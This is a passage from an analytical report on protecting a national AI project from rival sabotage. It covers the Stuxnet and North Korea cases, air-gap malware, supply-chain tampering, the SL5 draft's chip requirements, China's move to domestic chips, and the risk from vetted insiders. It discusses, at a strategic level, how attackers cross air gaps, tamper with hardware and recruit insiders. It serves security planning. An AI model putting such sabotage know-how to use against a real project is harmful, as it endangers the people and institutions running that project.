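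Those who think Stuxnet caused a substantial delay usually put it at about two years. American officials estimated a year and a half to two years, and Langner estimated two. Langner thinks the attackers wanted to shorten the centrifuges' working lives and make Iran's engineers doubt their competence, and he does not base his estimate on the number of broken machines. He points out that Pakistan got a similar design working within two years, while Iran took more than ten. But Iran may have had trouble with its centrifuges as early as 1987, two decades before the first known copy of Stuxnet, so the sabotage can explain only a small part of that difference.

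In February 2011, the Institute for Science and International Security argued more specifically that the attack had caused delay. Dawn reported that the institute called the effect "significant" because the attack had held up the plant's expansion and used up scarce replacements. Iran may have had materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges of this type, according to passages published in Iran Times. It had deployed 9,000 and lost an estimated 1,000 through ordinary breakage, so losing another 1,000 to the attack would have left it with materials for 1,000 to 4,000 more.

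Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium kept growing, however. Output rose significantly in the same three months that Iran was removing the broken machines, and the Institute itself concluded that the attack had not delayed the stockpile's growth. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, called the evidence of any impact "circumstantial and inconclusive". She argued that the IAEA's figures showed no setback, and that Stuxnet may even have helped Iran, because it taught the Iranians to protect their plants better and because other governments relaxed, believing the programme was in trouble (Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran’s nuclear program?*). The stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 to 8,271 kilograms between 2008 and 2013, according to the Cato Institute, which also quotes Lindsay as saying that Stuxnet caused at best "a temporary slow-down".

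The two sides largely accept the same figures. They disagree about how fast the programme would have grown without the attack, and Barzashka concedes that it might have grown faster. The Institute for Science and International Security (2011) calculated that by October 2011, two years after the attack, the plant was getting about as much enriched uranium from each unit of gas as it had in the summer of 2009. Readers could interpret this as a full recovery or as two years without progress.

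The evidence best supports the view that Stuxnet delayed the plant's expansion but did not interrupt its output. Two years seems to be the upper end of the plausible range for the delay, because some of the support for that figure comes from the government that reportedly ran the operation, and no outsider knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected. Even a two-year delay would have been only a partial success for a government that wanted to stop the programme.

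### Why the damage was limited

Langner thinks the attackers held back on purpose. He argues that they could have wrecked the whole plant at once, but that this would have set Iran back by no more than the same two years. Iran could already make these centrifuges in large numbers, and in the summer of 2010 it had about 5,000 in reserve as well as the 4,000 it was running. He adds that Pakistan lost about 4,000 centrifuges to an earthquake in 1981 and still built a bomb.

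Lindsay attributes the restraint to fear of discovery. A subtle attack can continue only while the victim does not notice it, so the attackers had to keep the damage small. In his longer study, *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), Lindsay argues that the complexity of such weapons makes attack harder and defence more feasible than most people assume. The Institute for Science and International Security suggested in 2011 that destroying centrifuges by cyberattack might simply be harder than it looks.

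A rival deciding whether to sabotage an AI project would want to know which of these explanations is right. A government that felt more threatened could do more than the earlier attackers only if they held back by choice or out of caution. Aanonsen reviews a related debate between Lennart Maschmeyer and Jason Healey. Maschmeyer argues that improving a cyber operation's speed, intensity or control tends to worsen the other two. Healey accepts this trade-off, but thinks past operations look weak partly because states have not yet been willing to take larger risks. Repeated attacks could also have a larger combined effect than any single one.

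Healey's argument applies well to a government that believes a rival's AI project threatens its survival, since such a government might not mind being caught. But willingness to take risks does not give it access to the project's systems or shorten the years of reconnaissance that a precise attack needs. It would probably launch a cruder attack sooner.

### The operation against North Korea

The United States tried to use a version of Stuxnet against North Korea's nuclear weapons programme at about the same time and failed, according to a Reuters report published in The Star as *US tried Stuxnet-style campaign against North Korea but failed* (2015). Stuxnet's developers had reportedly made a related program that would activate on computers with Korean-language settings, but American agents could not get it onto the machines that ran the weapons programme. A former senior intelligence official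 blamed North Korea's secrecy and the extreme isolation of its communications.

The sourcing is thin. Reuters relied on three unnamed people. One described the program, one had been briefed on the operation and explained why it failed, and the third had heard of the failure but knew no details. The National Security Agency, which reportedly led the operation, declined to comment. The only technical support is also second-hand, from an analyst at the security company Kaspersky Lab. Citing contacts he did not name, he said that software related to Stuxnet had infected a computer in North Korea in March or April 2010.

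If the report is right, the Iranian and North Korean cases come unusually close to a controlled comparison. Experts told Reuters that North Korea used centrifuges similar to Iran's and probably the same Siemens control software. Olli Heinonen, a former deputy head of the IAEA, thought Stuxnet could deal with both programmes, but said "you still need to get it in." The most obvious difference was how isolated the two countries were. Many Iranians used the internet, and Iranian companies dealt with firms around the world. North Koreans needed police permission to own a computer, and their country had one main internet connection, through China.

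North Korea had therefore isolated not only the site but almost everyone who might have carried the software in. A national AI project could copy the air gap, but it could hardly isolate the society around it. Its engineers would have phones and computers at home, its contractors would serve other customers, and its suppliers would be on the internet. In this respect, a project in the United States or China would be more like Natanz than like North Korea's weapons programme, although its staff and suppliers could still work under much stricter rules than the Iranians did.

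Secrecy may have protected North Korea as much as its isolation did. Stuxnet's creators knew what equipment was at Natanz, but the Americans may never have learned as much about North Korea's machines. Former officials and inspectors also doubted that a successful attack would have achieved much, because North Korea probably had at least one secret nuclear site and could make bombs from plutonium, which does not require centrifuges. An AI project could similarly keep a second site in reserve, although a large data centre is hard to hide.

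### Malware made for isolated networks

States have sent other programs besides Stuxnet across air gaps. The security company ESET surveyed malware built to reach isolated networks and found 17 sets of tools from a 15-year period. Researchers discovered four of them in 2020 alone, SecurityWeek reported. All 17 attacked Windows computers and used USB drives to carry data in and out. ESET's researchers said all were made for some form of espionage, according to The Hacker News (2021).

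All 17 sets of tools in the survey used USB drives, so a project that banned ordinary USB drives, or inspected every one on a separate machine, would obstruct them all. It would also have to keep its systems up to date and its staff careful, because an ESET researcher warned that an air gap alone does not stop attackers from exploiting lapses in either. The survey covers only tools that someone found, and investigators would have been less likely to notice an attack that used a less familiar route, such as equipment altered before delivery.

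The emphasis on espionage fits what isolated networks usually hold, but it means the survey provides less evidence about sabotage. ESET counted only tools that set up a covert channel between the isolated network and the attacker, so it might have missed a program carried in merely to destroy data, which would not need such a channel. But a spy who gets stolen files out of an isolated network has already brought hostile software in, and a saboteur needs only that first step. The 17 cases therefore suggest that several attackers could have delivered a destructive program if they had wanted to. It is uncertain whether the program would have done anything useful, since few of them would have known the target as well as Stuxnet's creators did.

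### What happened at Natanz afterwards

Attackers kept returning to Natanz, increasingly with physical force. In July 2020 an explosion and fire destroyed about three-quarters of a newly opened plant for assembling centrifuges. In April 2021 another explosion and a blackout hit the site (Zetter, *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges*). Officials and news reports disagreed about the cause of the 2021 attack and how much it destroyed, and Iran acknowledged damage to its centrifuges only after initial reports that there was none. In June 2025 Israel and the United States openly attacked Natanz and other targets in Iran.

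Iran had recovered from Stuxnet by drawing on spare centrifuges, and the 2020 explosion hit the building where it would have assembled new ones. The Strategist's *What caused the explosion at a nuclear facility in central Iran?* called that building critical to Iran's enrichment capacity but said the size of the setback was unclear. In 2021 the saboteurs reportedly attacked the electricity supply, which an air gap does not protect.

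This history fits the idea that attackers change their methods when a target hardens. According to reports collected by Law in Action, the United States and Israel chose Stuxnet over a physical attack to avoid blame and escalation. Iran then became more careful about its computers, and the next widely known attacks on Natanz used explosives.

The sequence does not prove that hardening caused the change. The political situation also changed in the ten years between Stuxnet's discovery and the 2020 explosion. The methods overlapped too. Someone had supplied Iran with sabotaged equipment before Stuxnet, and Israel reportedly assassinated Iranian nuclear scientists in the decade after it. A failed cyberattack in between might never have become public. It is safest to conclude only that closing one route did not make Iran's opponents give up, which is relevant to whether rivals would turn to physical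 attacks on AI sites.

Physical force has not always stopped a programme either. A book chapter from the Carnegie Endowment compares Stuxnet with Israel's 1981 air strike on Iraq's nuclear programme, which set Saddam Hussein back without ending his ambitions. Iraq rebuilt in secret, and the hidden programme moved so slowly that it had produced no weapon by the Gulf War of 1991. If secrecy was part of the reason, the strike delayed Iraq through the precautions it prompted as well as the damage it did. Precautions against cyber sabotage could slow an AI project in the same way.

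### What nobody has heard about

We cannot determine from the public record how often isolation works, because both attackers and defenders have reasons to keep quiet. An attacker who has covertly degraded a project wants its staff to keep blaming bad luck, and a defender who has caught an intruder may not want to reveal how. Aanonsen notes that even the record of the Stuxnet operation rests on opaque and selectively available sources. The failed operation against North Korea took about five years to reach the press.

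Someone submitted an early version of Stuxnet to a public malware-scanning service in 2007, but no antivirus company understood what it was. Researchers recognised it only years later, after they had learned what to look for from a more conspicuous version. If the attackers had never released that second version, the first might still be unidentified. The known cases may therefore leave out many attacks, and they probably overrepresent those that were noisy or spread by accident.

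In 2014 Lindsay asked where all the major cyberattacks were if attacking was so easy, and counted Stuxnet as the only known one to have damaged physical infrastructure. Lucas Kello replied that states might be holding back for fear of retaliation, and that nobody takes the absence of nuclear attacks as proof that nuclear weapons are weak. Both points are fair, but with one success, one reported failure and no count of the attempts, there is no basis for estimating a success rate. The two cases do show that an air gap can make a difference but doesn't always work.

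### Centrifuges and training runs

An AI project would suffer differently from the same kinds of attack.

| Damage | At an enrichment plant | In an AI project |
|---|---|---|
| Broken machines | Iran used its reserves, then had to build more | The project needs spare chips or has to wait for new ones |
| Loss of what the programme has made | Deleting files does not remove uranium from storage | An intruder can delete models and data, but the project can reload copies kept out of reach |
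| A sudden loss of power | Can break spinning centrifuges | Usually costs the work since the last checkpoint |
| Hidden faults | Staff replace machines without finding the cause | Staff draw wrong conclusions from experiments, and recent copies may contain the fault |

Backups make an AI project more resilient to open destruction. A project with good backups could recover from a wiped storage system in days, whereas Iran took months to replace its centrifuges. Backups are much less useful against sabotage that nobody notices, and Stuxnet went undetected for about three years. If an AI project discovered that someone had been altering its training code for three months, it would have to find the last version it trusted, repeat the work since then, and decide which research results it still believed.

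Sabotage of an AI project may also be harder to detect. Operators of an enrichment plant can weigh its product and know roughly how much to expect, but AI developers have no such reliable standard for a new model. They can, however, repeat part of a training run on separate machines and compare the results, which Iran could not do with a broken centrifuge. This takes extra computing time.

An AI project's rapid changes both help and hurt an attacker. Stuxnet's target was unusually stable. The centrifuge was a European design from around 1970, and Iran ran thousands of copies of it for years, so the attackers had time to study it and tailor their software to it. AI researchers rewrite their code continually, so a plan that relied on the details of that code might be useless within weeks. But these changes also require moving far more data and software across the air gap than a centrifuge plant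 needs, which gives attackers more chances to get malware in.

Frequent crossings of the air gap are most useful to an attacker for crude attacks that work on almost any computer, which are also the attacks that backups protect against best. Rapid change in the target's systems most hinders the precise, lasting interference that made Stuxnet effective. An attacker could get around this by concentrating on parts that change slowly, such as chips, operating systems and widely used software libraries. Stuxnet's creators did something similar when they exploited Windows and Siemens products, which they could buy and study at leisure. A rival could take the same approach against an AI project that writes its own training code but runs it on commercial equipment.

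## Domestic chips and control of the supply chain

If a project made its own chips and never sold them, a rival could not buy one to study. The third premise in the case for hardening is broader than this. It is that domestic hardware and strict vetting together close every path an air gap leaves open. Hardware is one such path because the project's own staff would carry an altered component across the air gap and install it.

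Like malware on a memory stick, such a component cannot receive orders or report back, so it is better suited to breaking down than to making a model slightly worse. But tampering is harder to detect in hardware than in software, because the programs that check a computer for tampering run on its chips and rely on them to work correctly. Thiergart and colleagues warn in their SL5 draft that an attacker who can modify a chip during manufacturing can install a backdoor that bypasses every other protection.

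### Tampering, hidden functions and refused deliveries

A project that depends on foreign equipment faces three distinct problems, and an air gap does little about two of them.

| Problem | Who causes it | What an air gap does | What buying at home does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered part: someone alters it in the factory, in transit or in storage | A rival's agents, perhaps without the maker's knowledge | Blocks outside commands, but not actions fixed in advance | Shortens the route that the project has to guard |
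| Hidden function: the product can do something its maker has not disclosed, such as switch itself off | The maker, perhaps on its government's orders | Blocks functions that need a signal from outside | Puts the maker under the project's own government |
| Refused delivery or repair: chips, spare parts or maintenance do not arrive | A foreign company or government | Nothing | Prevents it, if every stage of production is at home |

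Refusing to deliver chips can stop a national AI project, but it requires no software, so it is not cyber sabotage. A government may choose domestic chips mainly to avoid such a refusal.

Hidden functions are the problem that isolation handles best, since a remote off switch is useless if no signal can reach it. The exception would be a chip that needed regular permission from its maker to keep running, because isolation would shut it down. A project would want to make sure it had no such chips before isolating its systems.

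### What the SL5 draft requires of hardware

Thiergart and colleagues set requirements for the accelerators, the specialised AI chips, in the weight enclaves. The main ones are:

- A hardware root of trust, meaning a protected circuit that holds a secret key from the time of manufacture. With it, the chip can prove its identity and show which built-in software it started up with.
- Memory isolation that the accelerator itself controls. The host, the ordinary computer that feeds work to the accelerator, cannot read the protected memory even if an attacker has taken over the host completely.
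- Encryption of all data that passes between chips.
- Tamper protection for the parts of the chip that handle unencrypted data. If the chip detects interference, it may erase what it holds.

Encrypted links mostly guard against theft. The root of trust does more against sabotage, because it makes it harder to swap a chip or load altered software. Memory isolation also helps by limiting the harm from a compromised host. A saboteur could deliberately trigger automatic erasure, although a project with good backups would lose only time.

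All of this assumes an honest manufacturer. A key installed in the factory proves that a chip came from that factory, but not that nobody there changed the design. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want chip makers to take precautions against tampering during design, manufacturing and assembly. They also want projects to keep an inventory of suppliers ranked by importance, assess them continually, and extend security requirements to subcontractors several steps down the supply chain. Where a component carries too much risk, the project should develop its own. A state project would have an advantage here, because the US government's Trusted Foundry programme, which vets chip makers, is open to private companies only if they are working on a government contract.

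The project also has to inspect what it buys. Thiergart and colleagues call for testing a sample of accelerators before accepting them, to confirm that the memory isolation works and that the chips reject unsigned software. They recommend physically examining critical hardware in general, for example with X-rays, before first use and periodically afterwards.

Testing a random sample of chips is more likely to reveal tampering if the rival has altered many of them. Suppose a project buys 100,000 accelerators and the rival has tampered with 5% of them. Testing 100 at random would find at least one altered chip more than 99% of the time. If the rival has altered only 100 chips, testing 500 would find one about 39% of the time, and the project would have to test about 3,000 to have a 95% chance. These figures assume that the test always detects an altered chip. Sampling therefore works well against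 a plan to cripple much of a data centre, but poorly against a few carefully placed parts. A few dead chips would hardly matter, since projects replace those all the time, but a few that kept running and produced wrong results could do more harm.

Chips now on sale do not meet these requirements. On Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, memory isolation and code checking depend on a protected area in the host's main processor, so the accelerator is not independent of the host. The makers' security analyses also leave out physical attacks. According to Thiergart and colleagues, current products cannot stop an attacker from combining several individually approved operations to leak data. They see promise in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design for Huawei's Ascend chips whose security does not depend on the main processor. They also suggest running only routines that have been verified both individually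 and in combination, which a project could do without the chip maker's help.

Hardware security features take years to develop and must be in a chip's design before tapeout, when the designer sends the finished plans to the factory, so a buyer cannot add them later. A government that decided to harden a project in an emergency would have to use chips whose designers had chosen the security features long before.

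### What "domestic" adds and what it leaves open

Buying chips from a domestic maker removes a foreign vendor's leverage over the project. No foreign government could order the maker to add a hidden function or stop shipments. The project's own government could also investigate the factory's staff and watch the chips from production to installation.

Making chips at home does not remove the risk from insiders, who can work in a domestic factory as easily as in a foreign one. Production would also still depend on other countries. Engineers design chips with specialised software, much of it American, and the most advanced factories need Dutch lithography machines, which print the circuits. A rival that corrupted the design software could sabotage a chip that never left the country, and foreign technicians may have to service the machines.

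A domestic chip also needs protection after delivery. *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026) points out that an intruder can walk into a data centre where several companies rent space and alter hardware. A national project could avoid this by using its own buildings.

New domestic products are also likely to contain more ordinary faults. Thousands of customers have found and reported problems in Nvidia's chips and software, whereas a chip made for one project would have a single customer. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* calls the software for Chinese AI chips "bug-prone, poorly-documented, and unstable". Such faults slow the work and make sabotage harder to detect, because if training runs already crash every day, staff are less likely to investigate one more crash.

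Relying on one national supplier concentrates the risk, because a rival would have to infiltrate only one company and a single design flaw would affect every machine. Thiergart and colleagues recommend several suppliers for critical components where the market allows it, which may conflict with a rule to buy only at home. Repeating part of a job to check the results would also be more informative if the second run used another supplier's chips. The results would not match exactly, because different chips round numbers differently, but a large error shared by all of one maker's chips would stand out.

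A domestic-only rule protects better against pressure from a foreign government than against a rival's agents. If agents are the main concern, a project might do better with two well-inspected suppliers in friendly countries than with one at home.

### American dependence on Taiwan and China

The United States designs most of the leading AI chips but depends on other countries to make them. A 2025 report by Jeremie and Edouard Harris gives the fullest account of what this would mean for a national project. The brothers founded Gladstone AI, a firm that advises on the national security risks of AI. They spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including former special forces and intelligence personnel, and visited a large AI data centre with some of them.

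Chip production has two main stages. Fabrication puts the circuits onto silicon, and packaging joins the finished pieces to memory and other parts. Harris and Harris found that packaging was the more serious bottleneck. They estimated that the Arizona factory of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most AI chips, could produce the equivalent of about 11.5 million Nvidia H100 chips a year if it made nothing else, though at the time it was mostly making iPhone chips. TSMC could package about 11 million H100-equivalents a year, but almost all of that capacity was in Taiwan, so chips fabricated in Arizona would have had to go there to be finished. Harris and Harris noted in April 2025 that TSMC was expanding its packaging quickly, so these figures are probably out of date.

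They see two security risks in depending on Taiwan. China claims the island, and an invasion could cut off both stages of production. They also think Chinese spies and saboteurs have probably infiltrated TSMC heavily and could alter the built-in software on finished chips. They offer no public proof of this, but the company would be an obvious target.

Smaller parts are also a concern. Every server has a baseboard management controller, a chip that monitors temperature, power and memory and keeps running when the main machine is off. One Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes about 70% of the world's supply. These controllers have privileged access to the server, and Harris and Harris want the United States to develop a simple alternative that is easy to inspect. The accelerator-controlled isolation in the SL5 draft would reduce the danger, because an attacker who controlled the server could not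 read or change the accelerator's protected memory, though they might still be able to switch the server off.

Much of the electrical and cooling equipment comes from China, including transformers, generators, backup power supplies and cables. Harris and Harris say that most transformer substations contain Chinese parts that could serve as back doors for sabotage. As evidence of tampering, they cite a report by the American broadcaster CBN about electronics found in Chinese-made transformers. The evidence that the United States depends on these suppliers is much stronger than the evidence that China has already tampered with their products. Many of the details in Harris and Harris's own report are redacted, and they argue throughout for urgent government action.

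China could also use this dependence without tampering with anything. Harris and Harris expect delivery times for Chinese equipment to lengthen without explanation as China diverts parts to its own data centres. Buyers would find these delays hard to distinguish from ordinary shortages. The delays could be serious because some components already have waiting lists of several years. One data centre's security chief told them that the site would take six months to a year to reopen after losing one key component.

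A former intelligence official told Harris and Harris that the only guaranteed defence is to control every component from the mining of its minerals to its installation. The United States is far from meeting that standard, and Harris and Harris think it would take years to move the critical supply chains to America or its allies. Nevo proposes a more selective approach, in which the government would trace components from factory to data centre, including their transport routes, and then draw up lists of trusted suppliers. It might pay for domestic production of only the most critical parts and keep reserves of others, as it does with oil. A reserve would make a refused delivery less disruptive and leave more time for inspection. Reserves would work better for transformers than for AI chips, which soon become outdated.

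### China's move to its own chips

China has gone further than the United States in treating foreign AI chips as a security risk. In July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market under American export limits. The regulator demanded an explanation of "backdoor safety risks", and Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would allow remote control (CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*). According to TRT World, the regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia had mature technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely.

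Claims from unnamed experts are weak evidence about what the H20 contains. But the regulator also had in mind the Chip Security Act, a proposed American law that would require location tracking in export-restricted AI chips. Quartz's *China questions Nvidia over fears of security risks with its H20 chip* adds that the US commerce secretary had explained the renewed sales as a way to keep China "addicted" to American technology. That remark would give a government reason to distrust the supplier whether or not the current chip was compromised. The summons did not itself punish Nvidia, and Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* explains that a summons is typically not a penalty under Chinese law.

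In November 2025 the government went beyond asking questions and required new data centres with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips, two people told Reuters (The Jakarta Post's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, sources say*, 2025). Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and officials would decide case by case on projects that were further along. It was unclear whether the rule applied nationwide, but some projects stopped work because of it (StratNews Global's *China Orders State-Funded Data Centres To Use Domestic AI Chips*).

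By late 2026 Beijing was discouraging foreign chips well beyond state-funded sites, without banning them outright. The dispute had moved from the H20 to the more powerful H200, which the United States had begun to license for sale to approved Chinese customers. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in early November because Beijing would not approve large imports, two people told Reuters. Several big internet companies had still obtained about 10,000 each (AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026)). Officials had reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers for training models but should preferably run the models on Chinese chips.

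Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that the company was no longer shipping its US-approved AI chips to China, and gave no reason (Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026)). Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of these chips there in the previous quarter. The halt gave officials who feared dependence on an American supplier a practical example of one refusing to deliver.

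China's longer-term plans also leave some room for foreign technology. *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) describes a draft five-year plan for a national network of data centres in which local suppliers would provide at least 80% of the core technology, including AI chips. That may be a sensible target for industrial policy, but it is inadequate as a security standard because a saboteur could need only the up to 20% that may still come from abroad.

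### How much computing power the choice costs

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, gives a measure of what Chinese hardware can currently provide. It is one of China's largest AI data centres. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate from satellite images and public documents that it has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the Chinese site at about 81,000 H100-equivalents, which implies nearly 1.2 million for Colossus 2, and projects that Horinger will reach only 141,000 by early 2028.

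Cottier and Bye attribute Huawei's lag behind Nvidia in performance and efficiency to American export controls, so most of this gap does not come from choosing domestic hardware. The controls keep Nvidia's newest chips out of China and restrict the equipment Chinese factories need to make better chips. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. Memory is in particularly short supply. According to Epoch AI, even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its entire domestic supply of usable high-bandwidth memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

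China's loss from Beijing's preference for domestic chips is the amount it would gain if Beijing dropped that preference while the American controls stayed as they are.

| Computing power China lacks | Cause | Would dropping the preference restore it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's newest chips | US export controls | No |
| Greater output from Chinese factories | US controls on chipmaking equipment | No |
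| About 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong | Beijing's refusal to approve large imports | Yes, if the US still allowed delivery |
| Future H200 shipments | Nvidia's halt, as well as Beijing's limits | Not unless Nvidia resumed sales |
| Rented capacity in foreign data centres | US rules of November 2026 | No |

The chips in Hong Kong are the clearest loss from the choice. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100 and has more memory, so the 600,000 there would provide more than seven times the computing power of Horinger and about half that of Colossus 2. China would still need buildings and electricity for them, and the companies waiting for them would not necessarily hand them to a national project. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the export controls, estimates that three million H200s, five times the number in Hong Kong, would give China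 more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

Refusing foreign chips might eventually help Chinese manufacturers by giving them more customers, but for now they can already sell everything they make. SMIC, the leading Chinese chip manufacturer, is running at 98% of capacity, and buyers such as the AI developer DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest chips (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026, *Jensen Huang is back*). Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad because it cannot meet demand at home (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). China has other designers, including Alibaba, whose chief executive called its Zhenwu V900 the country's most powerful AI chip (Chan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*). But more designs do not help much while factory capacity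 is the limit, so each foreign chip that Beijing keeps out is currently mostly a net loss.

Foreign data centres supply roughly 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms, and since 19 November they have needed an American licence to provide significant amounts of it. A sealed project could not have used those data centres anyway, but the rule would affect it indirectly, because companies that had rented abroad would compete with it for chips at home. A state could give its project priority, but other Chinese developers would then get fewer chips.

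Domestic chips already work well enough for some inference, the work for which Beijing already steers companies towards them. In December 2026, DeepSeek said Huawei's Ascend chips were handling substantial live traffic for one of its models, according to TechNode. Training the most advanced models is harder, because thousands of chips have to work together for weeks and unstable software does more damage. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that claim is technically plausible and how close China is to training frontier models entirely on its own hardware. A hardened project would depend on domestic chips most for training, which is the stage a rival would most want to disrupt and the use for which the chips are least proven.

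## Vetting staff and limiting who has access

The third premise depends on staff as well as hardware, because an insider can do for a rival most of what an air gap prevents. The insider can install a program or alter code without an outside connection, find out which machines the project uses, choose when to act, and report whether the sabotage worked.

Vetting helps only against people who know they are working for the rival. Whoever carried Stuxnet into Natanz probably didn't know they were doing so, so a loyalty check would not have revealed a problem. Searching bags and banning personal devices would have been more useful.

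Sabotage by an insider who uses only software still counts as cyber sabotage, and leaving it out would overstate the case for hardening. But a government gets less from an insider operation than from a remote one. Recruiting an agent or placing one in a vetted team can take years, so a government that learned in spring that its rival would finish by autumn would probably not have time to do either, although leading intelligence services may already have someone in place. An arrested agent can also confess, which makes the operation harder to deny.

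RAND's catalogue of attacks, which Nevo reproduces, lists several ways to exploit people, including bribery, extortion and getting a chosen candidate hired. Checks before hiring work mainly against the planted candidate, because an employee who was loyal when hired can be bribed or extorted years later.

### Staff rules in the SL5 draft

Thiergart and colleagues assign every position to one of five sensitivity levels, based on how much access the position gives to the protected models and critical infrastructure. Each level adds to the requirements of the one below.

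| Level | Checks and monitoring | Obligations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Background form, periodic criminal-record checks, account audits | Confidentiality agreement, acknowledgement of monitoring |
| 3 | Closer monitoring | Reporting foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Interviews with the employee and with referees | Giving notice of travel, accepting two-person approval |
| 5 | Intensive monitoring of work on the most sensitive systems | Special rules for custodians of the weights, restrictions after leaving |

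The employer repeats the screening every 18 months at level 1 and every 13 months at level 5, and sooner if monitoring turns up something worrying. Since a rival could recruit someone the week after a screening, the monitoring in between probably matters more than the exact interval. But Thiergart and colleagues are unsure how much monitoring the privacy laws of California and Illinois allow, and many American AI researchers work in California.

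Two people have to approve any critical operation on a protected model, and at least one of them must hold level 5 if the operation involves the weights. The project can enforce this cryptographically by splitting a key so that neither person can act alone. The rule protects strongly against someone who wants to delete or replace a model, but less well against a subtly harmful change, which the second person may approve without noticing the harm. Thiergart and colleagues also let each organisation decide which operations need two people. A project worried about sabotage would want to include changes to training code and data, which a project worried only about theft might leave out.

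Similar rules apply to the buildings. Only level 5 staff may enter the secure areas unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including level 4 staff and visiting technicians, needs a level 5 escort, and the project logs what they do. These areas contain all of the isolated network's hardware and every place where staff can use it. Taken literally, the rule would require each researcher at a terminal to hold level 5, the highest level, or have an escort who does. The project would then be tempted to grant level 5 widely, which would defeat its purpose.

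### What a government clearance adds

Private employers may use only sources legally open to them. Their background form is modeled on the one for American security clearances, but they can't check the answers against government files. Thiergart and colleagues therefore suggest that companies may need classified contracts, arrangements to share information with the government, or new legal powers.

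Government investigators check an applicant's criminal and financial records and may interview friends, relatives and acquaintances. Some applicants also take a polygraph test, as AI Frontiers describes. A state can compare the results with what its intelligence agencies know about the rival's spies, which may be its greatest advantage over a company. Nevo wants federal agencies to design screening for AI staff, and cites the nuclear power regulator's rules as a precedent for exceptions to employment law. He also wants staff to have a clear way to tell the government about threats, so that someone facing extortion has an alternative to giving in.

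The American government also keeps checking people after it clears them, using continuous vetting systems that search records automatically and alert officials to anything new. These systems produced more than 100,000 alerts in one quarter of 2025, up from about 30,000 a quarter in 2023, according to *Personnel Vetting* (Czyz, 2026), testimony for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Such checks are well suited to finding arrests and debts, but they are unlikely to find an agent who acts out of conviction and stays out of trouble.

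Clearances have failed before. Edward Snowden was a contractor with a clearance when he took and leaked a large collection of secret documents. The National Security Agency then added safeguards beyond clearances, requiring two people to approve high-risk tasks and monitoring all its staff for unusual behaviour.

### The arithmetic of access

A project can reduce the risk from insiders by screening people better or by giving fewer people access. If each of *n* people is independently compromised with probability *p*, then all of them are loyal with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

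*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario about a race to superintelligence, starts from a rate of about 0.5% for the leading American developer. The table also shows half that rate, and the chance that at least two people are compromised, which matters if sensitive operations require two people.

| People with access | At least one, *p* = 0.25% | At least one, *p* = 0.5% | At least two, *p* = 0.5% |
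|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 92% | 99% | 96% |
| 200 | 39% | 63% | 26% |
| 100 | 22% | 39% | 9% |
| 20 | 5% | 10% | 0.4% |

Halving the number of people with access reduces the risk by almost exactly as much as halving the rate *p*. In practice, cutting access is more dependable because a manager can check it by counting who has access. A project can't count the spies its screening missed, so it can't tell whether a stricter procedure has halved *p* or changed nothing. Cutting access also makes the two-person rule much more effective. Going from 200 people to 100 cuts the chance of having at least two agents by about two-thirds, and those two would still have to be on duty together to get around the rule.

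A smaller team has drawbacks too. The rival can concentrate its recruiting on the people who remain, which may raise *p*. Dean assumes this extra effort and the tighter security roughly cancel out. If the rival already has one agent among 200 people, removing half of them at random will miss the agent half the time. A project can also make such cuts only if it can do without the people it removes. Dean expects that it can, because AI will have taken over much of the research.

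Dean reports a poll of about ten security specialists at an online forecasting session in January 2025. They estimated the chance that a government project with 200 top AI researchers would contain at least one foreign spy or coerced person, "even if selected to avoid this". They gave 51% for an American project and 32% for a Chinese one. By the formula above, those answers imply that about one person in 280 would be compromised in the American project and one in 520 in the Chinese one.

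The American figure is close to the 63% that the formula gives for Dean's rate, but this is weak confirmation because the sample is tiny and Dean used the poll in making his forecast. Parts of that forecast have already failed. Dean predicted that China would start merging its AI companies into a single national project around the middle of 2026, but this had not happened by early December. The poll is best read as evidence that people who work on AI security do not expect careful selection to keep a 200-person project free of compromised staff.

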